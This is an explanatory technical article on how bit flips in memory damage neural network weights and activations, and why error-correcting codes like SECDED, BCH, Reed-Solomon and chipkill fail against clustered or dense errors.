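# Error-correcting codes against many simultaneous bit flips in neural network memory: why they fall short and what alternatives exist

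## Stored network values and what a flipped bit does to them

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to stored data so that memory hardware can find and repair a few wrong bits in each block. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most neural networks rely on such codes. The codes work well when errors arrive one at a time, but when many bits in the same block flip together, they cannot repair them all. The harm from the remaining errors depends on what the bits encode. In a neural network they encode numbers, and some bits of a number matter far more than others.

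A neural network computes an output by passing its input through a series of layers. Its weights, also called parameters, are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes for each input. In a typical layer, each output is a sum of products, y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + …, where the x are activations and the w are weights. A language model, which writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, also keeps a key-value cache of activations from earlier tokens, which it rereads for every new token.

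All of these values are stored in memory as bits. DRAM, the ordinary main memory of a computer, holds each bit as a charge on a capacitor. High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) is DRAM built as stacks of chips beside the GPU, and it usually holds the weights and the key-value cache. SRAM, which is on the processor chip and supplies data to the arithmetic units, is faster but holds much less data.

The bit error rate (BER) is the fraction of stored bits that are wrong when the processor reads them. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collects typical ranges: 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for data-center DRAM with an error-correcting code, 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for on-chip SRAM at normal voltage, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for SRAM at reduced voltage, and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for hardware under radiation. A model with eight billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so a BER of 10⁻¹¹ leaves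 about one wrong bit and a BER of 10⁻⁹ leaves about 128. Most experiments simplify by flipping each bit independently with the same probability, although real faults often cluster.

### Integers: an error with a ceiling

Quantization means storing a number in fewer bits than training used, at the price of a small rounding error. In the common INT8 scheme, software divides each weight by a scale factor s and rounds the result to an integer q between −128 and 127. The network later reads the weight back as s × q. The eight bits b₇ to b₀ encode q in two's complement, where the top bit counts negatively:

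q = −128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + 16b₄ + 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀

A bit plane is the set of bits at one position across many stored values, so plane 7 holds all the sign bits. A flip in plane j moves the integer by exactly 2ʲ, up or down depending on what the bit was before, and so moves the weight by s × 2ʲ. Take s = 0.01 and a weight of 0.05, stored as the integer 5, or 00000101. A flip in plane 0 gives 4 and a weight of 0.04, which the network will hardly notice. A flip in plane 6 gives 69 and a weight of 0.69. In plane 7 the result is −123, a weight of −1.23. That is a bad error, but no pattern of flips can push the weight outside the range from −1.28 to 1.27. (The scale factor is itself a stored number, and a flip there would change every weight that shares it.)

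Fixed-range formats showed this advantage years before large language models. In *Robustness of Neural Networks against Storage Media Errors*, Qin, Sun and Vucinic (2017) stored each weight as a 16-bit position between the network's smallest and largest weights, so a single flip could move a weight by at most half that range. Their small network for reading handwritten digits scored 99.6% without errors and still about 97% when each bit of its weights had a 1% chance of being wrong. The task was easy, but a 1% BER is ten million times the rate at which some current models fail in floating point.

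### Floating point: an error without one

BF16, or bfloat16, is a 16-bit floating-point format in wide use for both training and inference (running a trained model). It has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form an integer e from 0 to 255, and seven mantissa bits m that hold the fraction. For ordinary values the number is

x = (−1)ˢ × 1.m × 2ᵉ⁻¹²⁷

The format reserves e = 0 for zero and extremely small numbers, and e = 255 for infinity and "not a number" (NaN), the result of an undefined operation.

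*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect of one flip in each field. A sign flip turns x into −x, so the error is 2|x|. Mantissa bit k, counting from zero at the most significant, has weight 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾, and flipping it changes x by a fraction 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾/1.m of its size. That is at most half of |x|, and even if all seven mantissa bits flip, the error stays below |x|. Flipping exponent bit p, counting from zero at the least significant, changes e by 2ᵖ and therefore multiplies or divides x by 2 raised to the power 2ᵖ. The factor is 2 for p = 0, 4 for p = 1, 16 for p = 2 and 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, for p = 7.

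The number 0.5 makes a good worked example. It equals 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so e = 126, which in binary is 01111110. The top exponent bit is 0. If it flips to 1, e becomes 126 + 128 = 254 and the value becomes 2²⁵⁴⁻¹²⁷ = 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Other flips of the same number do far less:

| Bit of 0.5 that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | about 0.504 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
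| Exponent bit 0 (0 to 1) | 1.0 |
| Exponent bit 1 (1 to 0) | 0.125 |
| Exponent bit 6 (1 to 0) | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Exponent bit 7 (0 to 1) | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

The direction of an exponent flip matters as much as its position. A change from 0 to 1 enlarges the value, while a change from 1 to 0 shrinks it toward zero, so the error cannot exceed the value itself. For any number smaller than 2 in magnitude, the top exponent bit is 0, so flipping it always enlarges the value. This applies to almost all weights, which Qin and colleagues observed to lie between −1 and 1. For numbers between 1 and 2, the same flip sets e to 255 and produces infinity or NaN. The next three exponent bits are already 1 for every magnitude from about 0.00003 up to 2, so a flip in one of them shrinks the value almost to zero. Networks usually survive losing one weight this way.

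The effect of a flip also depends on the number format. FP16, an older 16-bit format, has only five exponent bits, so flipping the top one from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2¹⁶. In Qin and colleagues' example, 0.33 becomes 21,840. A random flip has a 50% chance of hitting the exponent in BF16, about 31% in FP16 and 25% in the 32-bit format FP32. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) compared how well language models recover from flips in different formats. Quantized integers did best, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16.

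### How unprotected models fail

Ko and colleagues measured the effects of bit flips before proposing their own protection scheme. They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies images, and two Meta language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B, with about eight billion and one billion weights. All three ran in BF16. They flipped bits at random in the weights and activations, with every bit position equally likely, and ran 100 trials at each BER. They scored ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and the Llamas on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions on which guessing scores 25%.

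ResNet-50 kept its accuracy up to a BER of 10⁻⁹. At 10⁻⁸ most runs stayed reasonably accurate while some dropped toward zero, and at 10⁻⁷ most runs were near zero. Llama-3.1-8B lost accuracy at 10⁻¹⁰, and at 10⁻⁹ all of its trials scored no better than guessing. Llama-3.2-1B did slightly better, with some runs collapsing at 10⁻¹⁰ and most at 10⁻⁹. Scores varied widely between runs at the same BER, which points to a few extreme values as the cause. If damage built up evenly from many small errors, runs with similar numbers of flips would end with similar scores.

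A second experiment on Llama-3.2-1B tested that by restricting the flips to one bit position at a time. Flips in sign and mantissa bits did no significant harm until a BER of 10⁻⁵, while flips in exponent bits caused collapses at rates as low as 10⁻¹². One run of this model exposes about a billion weights and 156 billion activations, so a BER of 10⁻¹¹ on the top exponent bit alone means about 1.5 flips per trial. At that rate, performance fell close to guessing in 10 of 100 trials. At 10⁻¹², with an average of 0.15 flips per trial, 1 of 100 still collapsed. A single flip can therefore ruin a run, but it usually doesn't. If flips strike independently, both results fit a chance of roughly one in fifteen that a flip in the top exponent bit, the most dangerous position, ruins the run. Flips in the lower exponent bits also did severe damage at higher rates, such as 10⁻⁸.

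Exponent bits also matter most during training, according to *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), a study of wrong values that pass through hardware without warning. The researchers trained a 60-million-parameter language model for 1,000 steps while forcing errors at one bit position of a processor register. Only errors in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Errors in the lower exponent bits raised the model's loss (its prediction error), and errors in the higher ones produced NaN.

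### Why rounding is harmless and one exponent flip is not

Quantization changes nearly every weight in a network, but the network loses little accuracy. Each rounding error is at most half a step of the scale, and some errors are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel in a sum of thousands of products. A flipped exponent bit puts all of its error into one term. If one weight becomes 10³⁷ and its activation is not zero, the sum is effectively that one product.

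*From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (Mubarik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of random Gaussian noise and bit flips of equal variance on an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The flips left the images with a signal-to-noise ratio 28 to 40 decibels lower than the noise did, so the average size of a disturbance is a poor guide to the harm it does.

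In a language model, the oversized value then spreads. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry it to later layers, and attention, which combines information across tokens, passes it to other tokens. Normalization does even more damage because it rescales a whole vector of activations by a statistic of its entries, such as their root mean square. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of size about 1 and an error raises one of them to a million. The root mean square becomes a million divided by 64, or about 15,600. Dividing by it shrinks every correct entry to about 0.00006, which nearly erases the information in those entries even though none of them had a wrong bit.

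*ReaLM* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The researchers assumed memory was correct and put errors into the results of 8-bit matrix multiplications, so their evidence concerns how errors spread through the network. Components whose output feeds a normalization step were much more sensitive than others. Errors that passed through softmax, a function that converts scores to values between 0 and 1, stayed contained. Low-order bits had a negligible effect here too.

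Most flips do not cause serious errors. Many hit low-order bits, which barely change the value. Mubarik and colleagues flipped the same bit in every value of a chosen tensor (a block of activations) and found that all 16 of their models stayed within their quality limits when that bit was among the lowest four of the BF16 mantissa. Other flips shrink a value, and some hit values that the computation hardly uses. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, Huang and colleagues found that 20 to 30% of the experts were active on two test sets and that flips in the idle weights had no effect.

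The effect of a flipped bit also depends on the activation that the weight multiplies. An error Δw in a weight changes the output by x × Δw, so it has little effect where the activation x is small. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports that random flips in an INT8 version of the small language model OPT-125M rarely caused catastrophic failures, even at a BER of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The failures that did occur came from flips in weights that all multiplied the same activation channel, number 706. Its values reached about 6, while neighboring channels stayed within about ±0.2, so the same flip could change the output about thirty times as much there.

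### Are language models more fragile than image classifiers?

Ko and colleagues report a gap of two to three orders of magnitude in bit error rate (BER) and suggest that attention and residual connections are the likely reason. Other studies support the low failure rates but support the ranking much less, and the explanation is doubtful.

Wen and colleagues flipped bits in the parameters of three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and tested the models on competition mathematics problems. With errors in the attention and feed-forward parts, the output changed from flawed reasoning to meaningless tokens at bit error rates between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁸, close to the rates at which the Llama models failed. The embedding table, which converts tokens to vectors, tolerated higher error rates. The study did not include an image classifier for comparison.

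Huang and colleagues tested three language models on 13 tasks and found that a single random flip in FP16, averaged over all bit positions, lowered accuracy by at most about 4 points on multiple-choice questions and 5 on mathematics and code. The average is small because flips at most positions are harmless. When the flip was always in the top exponent bit, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini dropped from 84% to 63% on a set of yes-or-no questions, while at every other position it scored above 80%. Accuracy may also understate the damage. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models*, read the generated text as well as scoring it, and report significant loss of quality even where accuracy seemed resilient.

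Model size complicates the comparison, because ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights and Llama-3.1-8B has 320 times as many. At an equal BER, the language model therefore receives 320 times as many wrong weight bits. That alone could account for a gap of two orders of magnitude, even if attention has no special weakness. But Wen and colleagues found that model size by itself did not determine robustness, so size can't be the full explanation.

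The best evidence against the architectural explanation comes from Mubarik and colleagues, who tested convolutional networks and transformers (the attention-based design behind language models) under the same protocol. In both families, errors in the low bits were harmless, but performance dropped sharply when errors reached bits near the exponent. Where the drop began depended on the number format. In FP16, the models differed only modestly, with ResNet-50 tolerating errors in any of the 11 lowest bits and Llama-3 8B in any of the 9 lowest.

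Mubarik and colleagues' results on random flips are harder to reconcile with the Llama collapses. All 16 models stayed within 1% of normal quality with up to one value in 10,000 containing a flipped bit. For 16-bit values, that is a BER of about 6 × 10⁻⁶, thousands of times the rate that reduced both Llamas to chance-level performance or close to it. Much of the difference is probably due to where the flips were injected. Mubarik and colleagues mainly corrupted the outputs of feed-forward blocks and the attention scores just before softmax, where an oversized value can do limited harm, whereas Ko and colleagues exposed every weight and activation.

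## How an error-correcting code works and where its capacity ends

Almost any pattern of 16 bits is a valid BF16 number, so memory hardware cannot detect a damaged weight from its bits alone. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits, called check bits, which make most patterns of the combined bits invalid. *Error Correction Code (ECC) in DDR Memories* (Sankaranarayanan, 2020) describes how this works in ordinary computer memory. When the memory controller writes a block of data, it computes check bits from the data and stores both together as a codeword. When it reads the block, it recomputes the check bits and compares them with the stored ones. If they match, the controller sends the data to the processor. If they differ, it can use the pattern of differences to identify which bits flipped, if few enough flipped.

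### A code small enough to work by hand

Richard Hamming published the classic example in 1950. It protects four data bits with three check bits. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7, and put the check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4 and the data at positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The encoder sets each check bit so that its group of positions contains an even number of 1s:

- Group 1: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
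- Group 2: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- Group 4: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Each position belongs to the groups whose numbers add up to it. Position 6 is 4 + 2, so it is in groups 4 and 2.

For the data 1011, group 1 contains the data bits 1, 0 and 1. The number of 1s is already even, so check bit 1 is 0. Group 2 contains 1, 1 and 1, so check bit 2 is 1 to make the count even. Group 4 contains 0, 1 and 1, so check bit 4 is 0. The codeword is 0110011.

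Suppose bit 6 flips, so that the memory returns 0110001. The decoder recounts the 1s in each group and finds an even count in group 1 but odd counts in groups 2 and 4, which means those two groups fail the check. The list of failed groups is called the syndrome. Adding their numbers gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the error, so the decoder flips bit 6 back.

Suppose bits 5 and 6 flip together, giving 0110101. Group 4 contains both, so its count stays even. Groups 1 and 2 each contain one of the flipped bits, so their checks fail. Because 1 + 2 = 3, the decoder flips bit 3, which was correct. The result, 0100101, has three wrong bits but is a valid codeword, so the processor receives the data 0101 instead of 1011 with no warning. This is called a miscorrection, and it is one source of silent data corruption.

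### Distance

The Hamming distance between two words is the number of positions at which they differ. A code's minimum distance, d, is the smallest distance between any two of its codewords. A decoder replaces a damaged word with the nearest codeword, and this is certain to restore the original as long as the number of errors is no more than

t = ⌊(d − 1)/2⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. This t is the code's correction capability. The seven-bit code has d = 3 and so t = 1. A system that only needs to detect errors can do better, because it takes at least d flips to turn one codeword into another. Any pattern of up to d − 1 errors must leave an invalid word.

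*Bamboo ECC* (Kim, Sullivan and Erez, 2015) explains what happens when a word has more than t errors by picturing each codeword at the center of a ball that contains every word within distance t. If the errors move the word into another codeword's ball, the decoder miscorrects it. If the word lands in a gap between balls, the decoder reports a detected uncorrectable error.

The seven-bit code has 16 codewords, and each ball holds eight words (the codeword and its seven neighbors), so the balls cover all 128 possible seven-bit words and leave no gaps. The decoder therefore miscorrects every double error. Practical memory codes leave gaps on purpose, and much of code design is deciding how large to make them.

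### SECDED, the standard memory code

One more check bit lets the decoder detect double errors. The encoder chooses it so that the whole codeword has an even number of 1s, which raises d from 3 to 4. A single flip makes the total odd, and the syndrome gives the position of the flipped bit. After two flips the total is even but some groups fail their parity checks. No single flip can produce that combination, so the decoder reports an error and leaves the data unchanged. Engineers call such a code SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error detection.

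For 64 data bits, seven group checks give 2⁷ = 128 possible syndromes, enough to assign a different one to each of the 71 bit positions and reserve one for "no error". The overall parity bit brings the total to eight check bits and a 72-bit codeword, which is why server memory modules with error correction are 72 bits wide. The check bits add 12.5% to the storage needed.

Three or more flips exceed the code's guarantee. Eight check bits allow 256 syndromes, of which the decoder accepts 73: one for a clean word and 72 for single-bit errors. If heavy damage makes every syndrome equally likely, the decoder accepts the damaged word 28.5% of the time (73/256), either leaving it unchanged or "repairing" it wrongly. Kim and colleagues simulated a milder case, in which a fault hits the four bits that one memory chip supplies in one transfer step and each bit has a 50% chance of flipping. SECDED corrected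 27% of these faults, flagged 56% and passed wrong data without warning in 18%.

### Codes for other kinds of damage

Bose-Chaudhuri-Hocquenghem (BCH) codes extend Hamming codes to correct several errors anywhere in the codeword. They suit independent errors that fall in the same block, such as those from two or three weak memory cells. In the notation BCH(n, k, t), n is the total number of bits, k is the number of data bits and t is the number of correctable errors. *Stealth ECC* (Lee, Koo and colleagues, 2022) compares three codes that fit a 72-bit word: BCH(72,64,1), BCH(72,57,2) and BCH(72,50,3). Among these, each additional correctable error requires seven more check bits, which leaves seven fewer bits for data.

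Many memory faults damage bits that sit close together, because those bits share a wire or a chip. A Reed-Solomon code suits these faults because it treats a group of bits as one symbol and repairs the whole symbol, however many of its bits are wrong. It needs two check symbols for every symbol it can correct.

An example with ordinary remainders shows how two check symbols can reveal the size and position of one error. Suppose the data symbols are 3, 1, 4 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The first check symbol is their sum, 13, which leaves remainder 2. The second is the sum with each symbol multiplied by its position, 1×3 + 2×1 + 3×4 + 4×5 = 37, which leaves 4. If the third symbol changes from 4 to 9, the plain sum becomes 18, which leaves 7. This is 5 more than the first check symbol, so the size of the error is 5. The weighted sum becomes 52, which leaves 8, or 4 more than the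 second check symbol. That difference must equal the error times its position, and 5 × 3 = 15 leaves 4, so the error is in position 3. The decoder subtracts 5 from the third symbol and recovers 4. Real Reed-Solomon codes work the same way but use a finite field, an arithmetic in which every result is again a symbol of the same number of bits.

With two wrong symbols, the method fails in one of two ways. If the first and second symbols are each 1 too high, the plain sum is off by 2 and the weighted sum by 3. The only position that fits is 7, since 2 × 7 = 14 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 11, but there is no seventh symbol, so the decoder flags an error. If the first and third symbols are each 1 too high, the two sums are off by 2 and 4, which fits position 2 exactly. The decoder then changes the second symbol, which was correct.

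Chipkill uses a symbol code to survive the loss of an entire memory chip. Server modules spread each block over many chips, with each symbol of a codeword stored in a different chip, so a dead chip damages only one symbol per codeword. Kim and colleagues infer that newer AMD processors form each 8-bit symbol from two 4-bit transfers from the same chip, using 16 chips for data and two for check symbols.

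On-die codes correct errors inside the memory chip, before the data leaves it. A chip of DDR5, the current generation of standard server memory, adds eight check bits to every 128 data bits and can correct one wrong bit among them, according to Sankaranarayanan. This suits isolated weak cells, but it can't correct errors that arise on the wires between chip and processor. HBM3, a recent generation of High Bandwidth Memory, has a stronger internal code, which Ko and colleagues describe as correcting one 16-bit symbol with 12.5% extra storage inside the stack.

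| Code | Check bits | Certain to repair | Fault it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SECDED, server module | 8 per 64 data bits | Any one bit | One weak or disturbed cell |
| BCH(72,50,3) | 22 per 50 data bits | Any three bits | Several unrelated cell errors |
| Chipkill with 8-bit symbols | 16 per 128 data bits | One symbol | A failed chip |
| DDR5 on-die code | 8 per 128 data bits | One bit inside the chip | Weak cells |
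| HBM3 on-die code | 32 per 256 data bits | One 16-bit symbol | Faults in a shared line within the stack |

Stacking one code on another usually helps, but the inner code can make some errors worse. In *SCREME*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated DDR5 chipkill with and without on-die correction. For two single-bit faults in different chips, chipkill alone repaired 87.5% of cases, failing when both faults fell in the same codeword. Adding the on-die code raised this to 100%. But when two chips each had a two-bit fault, chipkill alone repaired 47% of cases and the combination repaired none. The on-die code can correct only one bit, so when two are wrong it may flip a third, which spreads the errors over more codewords. The combination still detected every case with two-bit faults in two chips, whereas chipkill alone left 1.7% undetected.

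### What 16 check bits can do on a GPU

Ko and colleagues report that GPU memory usually has 16 check bits for every 256 bits of data, an overhead of 6.25%. Those 256 bits hold sixteen BF16 weights. The 16 check bits allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 syndromes, and this number limits what the code can do. One syndrome must mean "no error". A designer can assign each of the others to one specific correction or use it only to signal that an error occurred.

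The codeword has 272 bits, so a SECDED code assigns 272 syndromes to single-bit errors and one, the zero syndrome, to the absence of an error. A large random error produces one of these 273 syndromes by chance with a probability of 273/65,536, or 0.42%. The decoder flags the other 99.6%, the figure Ko and colleagues report. This rate is an average over errors with odd and even numbers of flips. In a SECDED code with an overall parity condition, an odd number of flips can reach only half of the syndromes, and that half contains all 272 single-bit syndromes. About 0.8% of errors with an odd number of flips greater than one therefore end in a miscorrection, while errors with an even number almost never do.

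The alternative GPU makers consider is a Reed-Solomon code with 32 data symbols and two check symbols, each eight bits long. It can repair any one of the 34 symbols. Each symbol can be wrong in 2⁸ − 1 = 255 ways, so repairable errors account for 34 × 255 = 8,670 syndromes. The decoder also accepts the syndrome for an error-free word, so it accepts 8,671 of the 65,536 possible syndromes, or 13.2%, and flags 86.8% of larger random errors. The code can fix eight times as many adjacent bits as SECDED, but when there are too many errors to correct, it passes wrong data about thirty times as often.

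| Use of the 16 check bits | Syndromes accepted | Larger random errors flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 1 | 99.998% |
| SECDED | 273 | 99.6% |
| Correction of any 8-bit symbol | 8,671 | 86.8% |
| Correction of any two bits | 37,129 | 43.3% |

The last row is hypothetical. There are enough syndromes to give a different one to each of the 272 × 271/2 = 36,856 two-bit patterns, each single-bit error and the clean word. That does not guarantee that such a code exists, and the standard BCH construction would need 18 check bits at this length. Even if one exists, it would pass more than half of all random errors of three or more bits as good data.

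For three-bit errors the count itself rules out a code. There are

272 × 271 × 270/6 = 3,317,040

ways to flip three bits out of 272, about 51 for every syndrome. When two error patterns share a syndrome, the decoder receives identical evidence for both and can make only one repair. No code with this budget, however clever, can correct every three-bit error. By counting alone, that would take at least 22 check bits, and the BCH construction needs 27.

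Ko and colleagues write that vendors often prefer SECDED for its better detection. NVIDIA's *H100 Tensor Core GPU Architecture* (2022) specifies SECDED for the H100's high-bandwidth memory and for its caches and registers, the small memories on the processor chip. NVIDIA's documentation of memory errors, which covers the Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell generations, still lists "ECC correction of single bit errors" as a feature. It also lists a 10% improvement in "uncorrectable error to correctable error coverage", which may mean that some newer chips repair slightly more than a plain SECDED code would.

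Most of the documented features deal with errors that the code cannot repair. Error containment keeps an uncorrectable error from affecting other applications on the same GPU. Page offlining takes the damaged region out of use, and row remapping replaces a bad row of memory cells with a spare one at the next restart. According to NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, which sets out when a customer may return a faulty GPU, a remapping fails if the same bank of memory has already had eight rows replaced for uncorrectable errors, or once the GPU has made 512 such replacements. The policy also shows that some on-chip memories have only parity, a single check bit that can detect an odd number of flips but cannot correct them.

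None of these measures recovers the lost bits, so a GPU with SECDED usually fails by stopping the application and only occasionally by returning wrong data. The wrong data still matters for a neural network, because a miscorrection adds one more wrong bit, and nearly half the positions in a codeword of BF16 values hold exponent bits.

### Why a 32-bit burst needs 64 check bits

A fault in shared circuitry can corrupt many neighboring bits at once. Ko and colleagues give the example of a sub-wordline driver, a circuit in HBM3 that switches on a short row of cells and typically serves 32 data bits per access. If it fails, any of those 32 bits may be wrong.

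Exact repair of such a fault takes at least 64 check bits. To see why, we can divide the codeword into 32-bit groups and treat each group as one symbol. Correcting any one wrong symbol requires t = 1 and therefore d = 3, so any two codewords must differ in at least three groups. If we delete the same two groups from every codeword, any two codewords still differ in at least one remaining group. The shortened codewords therefore still distinguish all 2²⁵⁶ possible blocks of data, which takes at least 256 bits. With the 64 deleted bits restored, the full codeword has at least 256 + 64 bits, of which at least 64 are check bits.

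By the same reasoning, repairing any one aligned group of b bits takes at least 2b check bits. Sixteen check bits can therefore repair a group of at most eight bits, and the Reed-Solomon code above reaches this limit. HBM3's on-die code also reaches the limit, repairing groups of 16 bits with 32 check bits. Because Reed-Solomon codes already meet the bound, no other code could repair a larger aligned group with the same number of check bits.

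The share of faults a code can repair drops abruptly beyond its limit. Ko and colleagues simulated an HBM3-style memory with the 16-bit on-die code and 16 more check bits that the processor used only for detection. This setup repaired every fault confined to one aligned 16-bit group. For faults across 32 bits, it repaired 0.003% and flagged 99.996%.

Half of the 64 check bits are needed only to locate the bad group. If the hardware already knew which group was bad, any two codewords would need to differ in only two groups, and 32 check bits would be enough.

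### The price of a stronger code

A code with more than 16 check bits added little reliability in simulated server memory. Lee and colleagues simulated seven years of operation with a fault model based on field statistics and compared BCH codes that fit the 72-bit word of a standard module. BCH(72,50,3), which corrects three bits per word, took 28% more storage than SECDED, which corrects one, and lowered the probability of a system failure by only 1.4%. The gain was probably small because many realistic faults damage a whole row or chip and overwhelm a three-bit code as easily as a one-bit code.

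Longer codewords avoid the extra storage. BCH(573,512,6) corrects six errors in 512 data bits with 61 check bits, which is slightly less overhead than SECDED has, because check bits are more efficient when they cover a larger block. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, the failure probability fell as codewords grew, but decoding time rose steeply, which delays every read that needs decoding.

A more basic problem is that long codewords would make GPUs fetch data they don't need. According to Ko and colleagues, GPUs read memory in pieces as small as 32 bytes to avoid this. A codeword that covered 128 bytes would have 64 check bits at the same 6.25% overhead, enough by the bound above to repair a 32-bit burst, but the hardware would have to fetch all 128 bytes to check any 32 of them. To change 32 bytes, it would first have to read the rest of the codeword to compute new check bits.

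Early chipkill designs had a similar drawback because they combined two memory channels, the parallel paths between processor and memory, to make one wide codeword. Kim and colleagues cite Fujitsu measurements in which this pairing reduced the performance of a server with eight memory modules by 6% on general commercial software and by 43% on a benchmark that mostly moves data. With four modules, the losses were 28% and 46%. Text generation is closer to the data-moving benchmark because it constantly rereads stored values.

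Chipkill with 8-bit symbols fits in a single channel, but it always needs two extra chips for check data, so its storage overhead has grown as channels have become narrower. In *SCREME*, Xie, Li and colleagues put the overhead at 12.5% in DDR4, with 16 data chips, and at 25% in DDR5, with eight. They expect 50% in DDR6.

### Cheaper parity and better layouts

*SCREME* argues that check bits need not cost as much as data bits. One of Chipkill's two check symbols is enough to detect an error, and the decoder needs the other only to repair it. Since errors are rare, the second symbol can sit on a slower, cheaper chip that the controller writes to but rarely reads. In simulations with processor benchmarks, a check chip at half the normal speed reduced performance by less than 0.1%, and the slowest chip tested reduced it by about 3%. The slower chips cut the price of check storage by a factor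 of 2 to 6 at 2022 prices and 1.4 to 3.2 at 2024 prices.

This approach suits server modules, whose chips are separate parts that a manufacturer can mix. It is less clear how a GPU with stacked memory would use it. Memory makers would also have to let users control chip connections that are now fixed at the factory.

*Bamboo ECC* keeps the number of check bits the same or reduces it, and changes which bits they cover. A conventional SECDED codeword contains the bits that arrive together in one step of a transfer. Kim and colleagues instead build each 8-bit symbol from the bits that one pin of a chip delivers over eight successive steps, and they combine the whole 64-byte transfer into one codeword. Field studies had found that most DRAM faults affect a single pin, and in this layout such a fault damages one symbol.

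The long codeword also makes detection far better. One version has 64 data symbols and four check symbols, half the redundancy of SECDED, and corrects one wrong symbol. Its 32 check bits allow about 4.3 billion syndromes, but its decoder accepts only 68 × 255 + 1 = 17,341 of them. A large random error therefore has about a 0.0004% chance of going undetected, which matches the simulations. SECDED on the same memory let up to 23.5% of some combined faults through undetected. When two separate bits were wrong, however, this version of the Bamboo code flagged every case but fixed none, whereas SECDED fixed 87% because the errors usually fell in different codewords.

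A stronger version uses the full 12.5% and can correct the errors from a dead chip or two separate bad pins. Its encoder needs about 25,000 logic gates, compared with about 1,600 for AMD's chipkill. Kim and colleagues call this a small area on a modern processor and note that the slow part of decoding runs only after an error.

The most relevant evidence for GPUs comes from *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* (Sullivan, Saxena and colleagues, 2021), a study by a team that included NVIDIA researchers. The team exposed HBM2, the generation before HBM3, to a particle beam and found that multi-bit errors clustered in ways they attribute to the memory's internal structure. They designed codes around those clusters. Compared with SECDED, these codes reduced the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude and uncorrectable errors by a factor of up to 7.87, with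 no additional check bits and probably no loss of speed.

These results weaken the claim that better protection must require more memory. A plain SECDED layout uses its check bits poorly when faults cluster, but a better layout does not raise the limit on how many error patterns a decoder can repair. With 16 check bits that limit is at most 65,535, and the designer can only choose which patterns to cover. Choosing well depends on knowing the shape of the faults in advance, and errors of an unexpected shape, or several faults in the same block, still exhaust the code's capacity. In Kim and colleagues' simulations, the stronger Bamboo code repaired only 27% of cases in which a bad pin coincided with a fault of up to four bits elsewhere. It flagged the rest, partly because its designers had set the decoder to reject any repair scattered over several chips.

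## Sparse and dense errors

SECDED can repair one wrong bit per codeword, so it works well as long as almost no codeword contains two. *MILR* (Ponader, Kundu and Solihin, 2020) states the assumptions behind this: errors fall on bits at random, and several errors in one word are improbable. Errors that fit these assumptions are sparse. Errors are dense when a codeword contains more wrong bits than its code can correct. This can happen when wrong bits are so common that too many often fall in the same codeword by chance, or when a single fault produces many of them in one place.

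### Errors that strike independently

Let p be the BER, and suppose each of the 72 bits in a SECDED codeword is wrong with probability p, whatever happens to the others. The chance of no error is (1 − p)⁷² and the chance of exactly one is 72p(1 − p)⁷¹, so

P(two or more) = 1 − (1 − p)⁷² − 72p(1 − p)⁷¹

For small p this is close to 2,556p², because 72 bits form 72 × 71/2 = 2,556 pairs. SECDED is so effective against sparse errors because of the square, which makes double errors a hundred times rarer when the BER falls tenfold.

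A model with eight billion 16-bit weights fills two billion of these codewords. The table shows how many would contain more errors than SECDED can repair.

| BER | Chance of two or more errors in a codeword | Such codewords in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000005 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.0025% | 51,000 |
| 1% | 16% | 325 million |
| 6% | 93% | 1.9 billion |

At a BER of 10⁻⁶, the model's memory has about 144,000 wrong bits, counting check bits, and SECDED corrects all of them except those in about five codewords. At a BER of 1%, it fails in one codeword out of six.

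A large number of flips is therefore not a problem in itself. If a thousand flips land at random among a billion 64-bit words, they form 499,500 pairs, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of sharing a word, so the chance that any two flips share a word is about 1 in 2,000. A shared word becomes more likely than not only at about 37,000 flips. A failed sub-wordline driver, by contrast, can corrupt 32 bits of a single block at once. If each of those bits has an even chance of flipping, about 16 are wrong. Averaged over the whole model, that is a BER of only 10⁻¹⁰, at which independent errors would almost never overload a codeword. So two memories with the same BER can need very different protection.

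Even a weak tendency for flips to cluster makes double errors much more likely. At a BER of 10⁻⁹, if one flip in a thousand brings a second flip in the same 72-bit codeword, the chance of a double error is roughly 72 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻³ = 7.2 × 10⁻¹¹, about 28,000 times what it would be if flips were independent.

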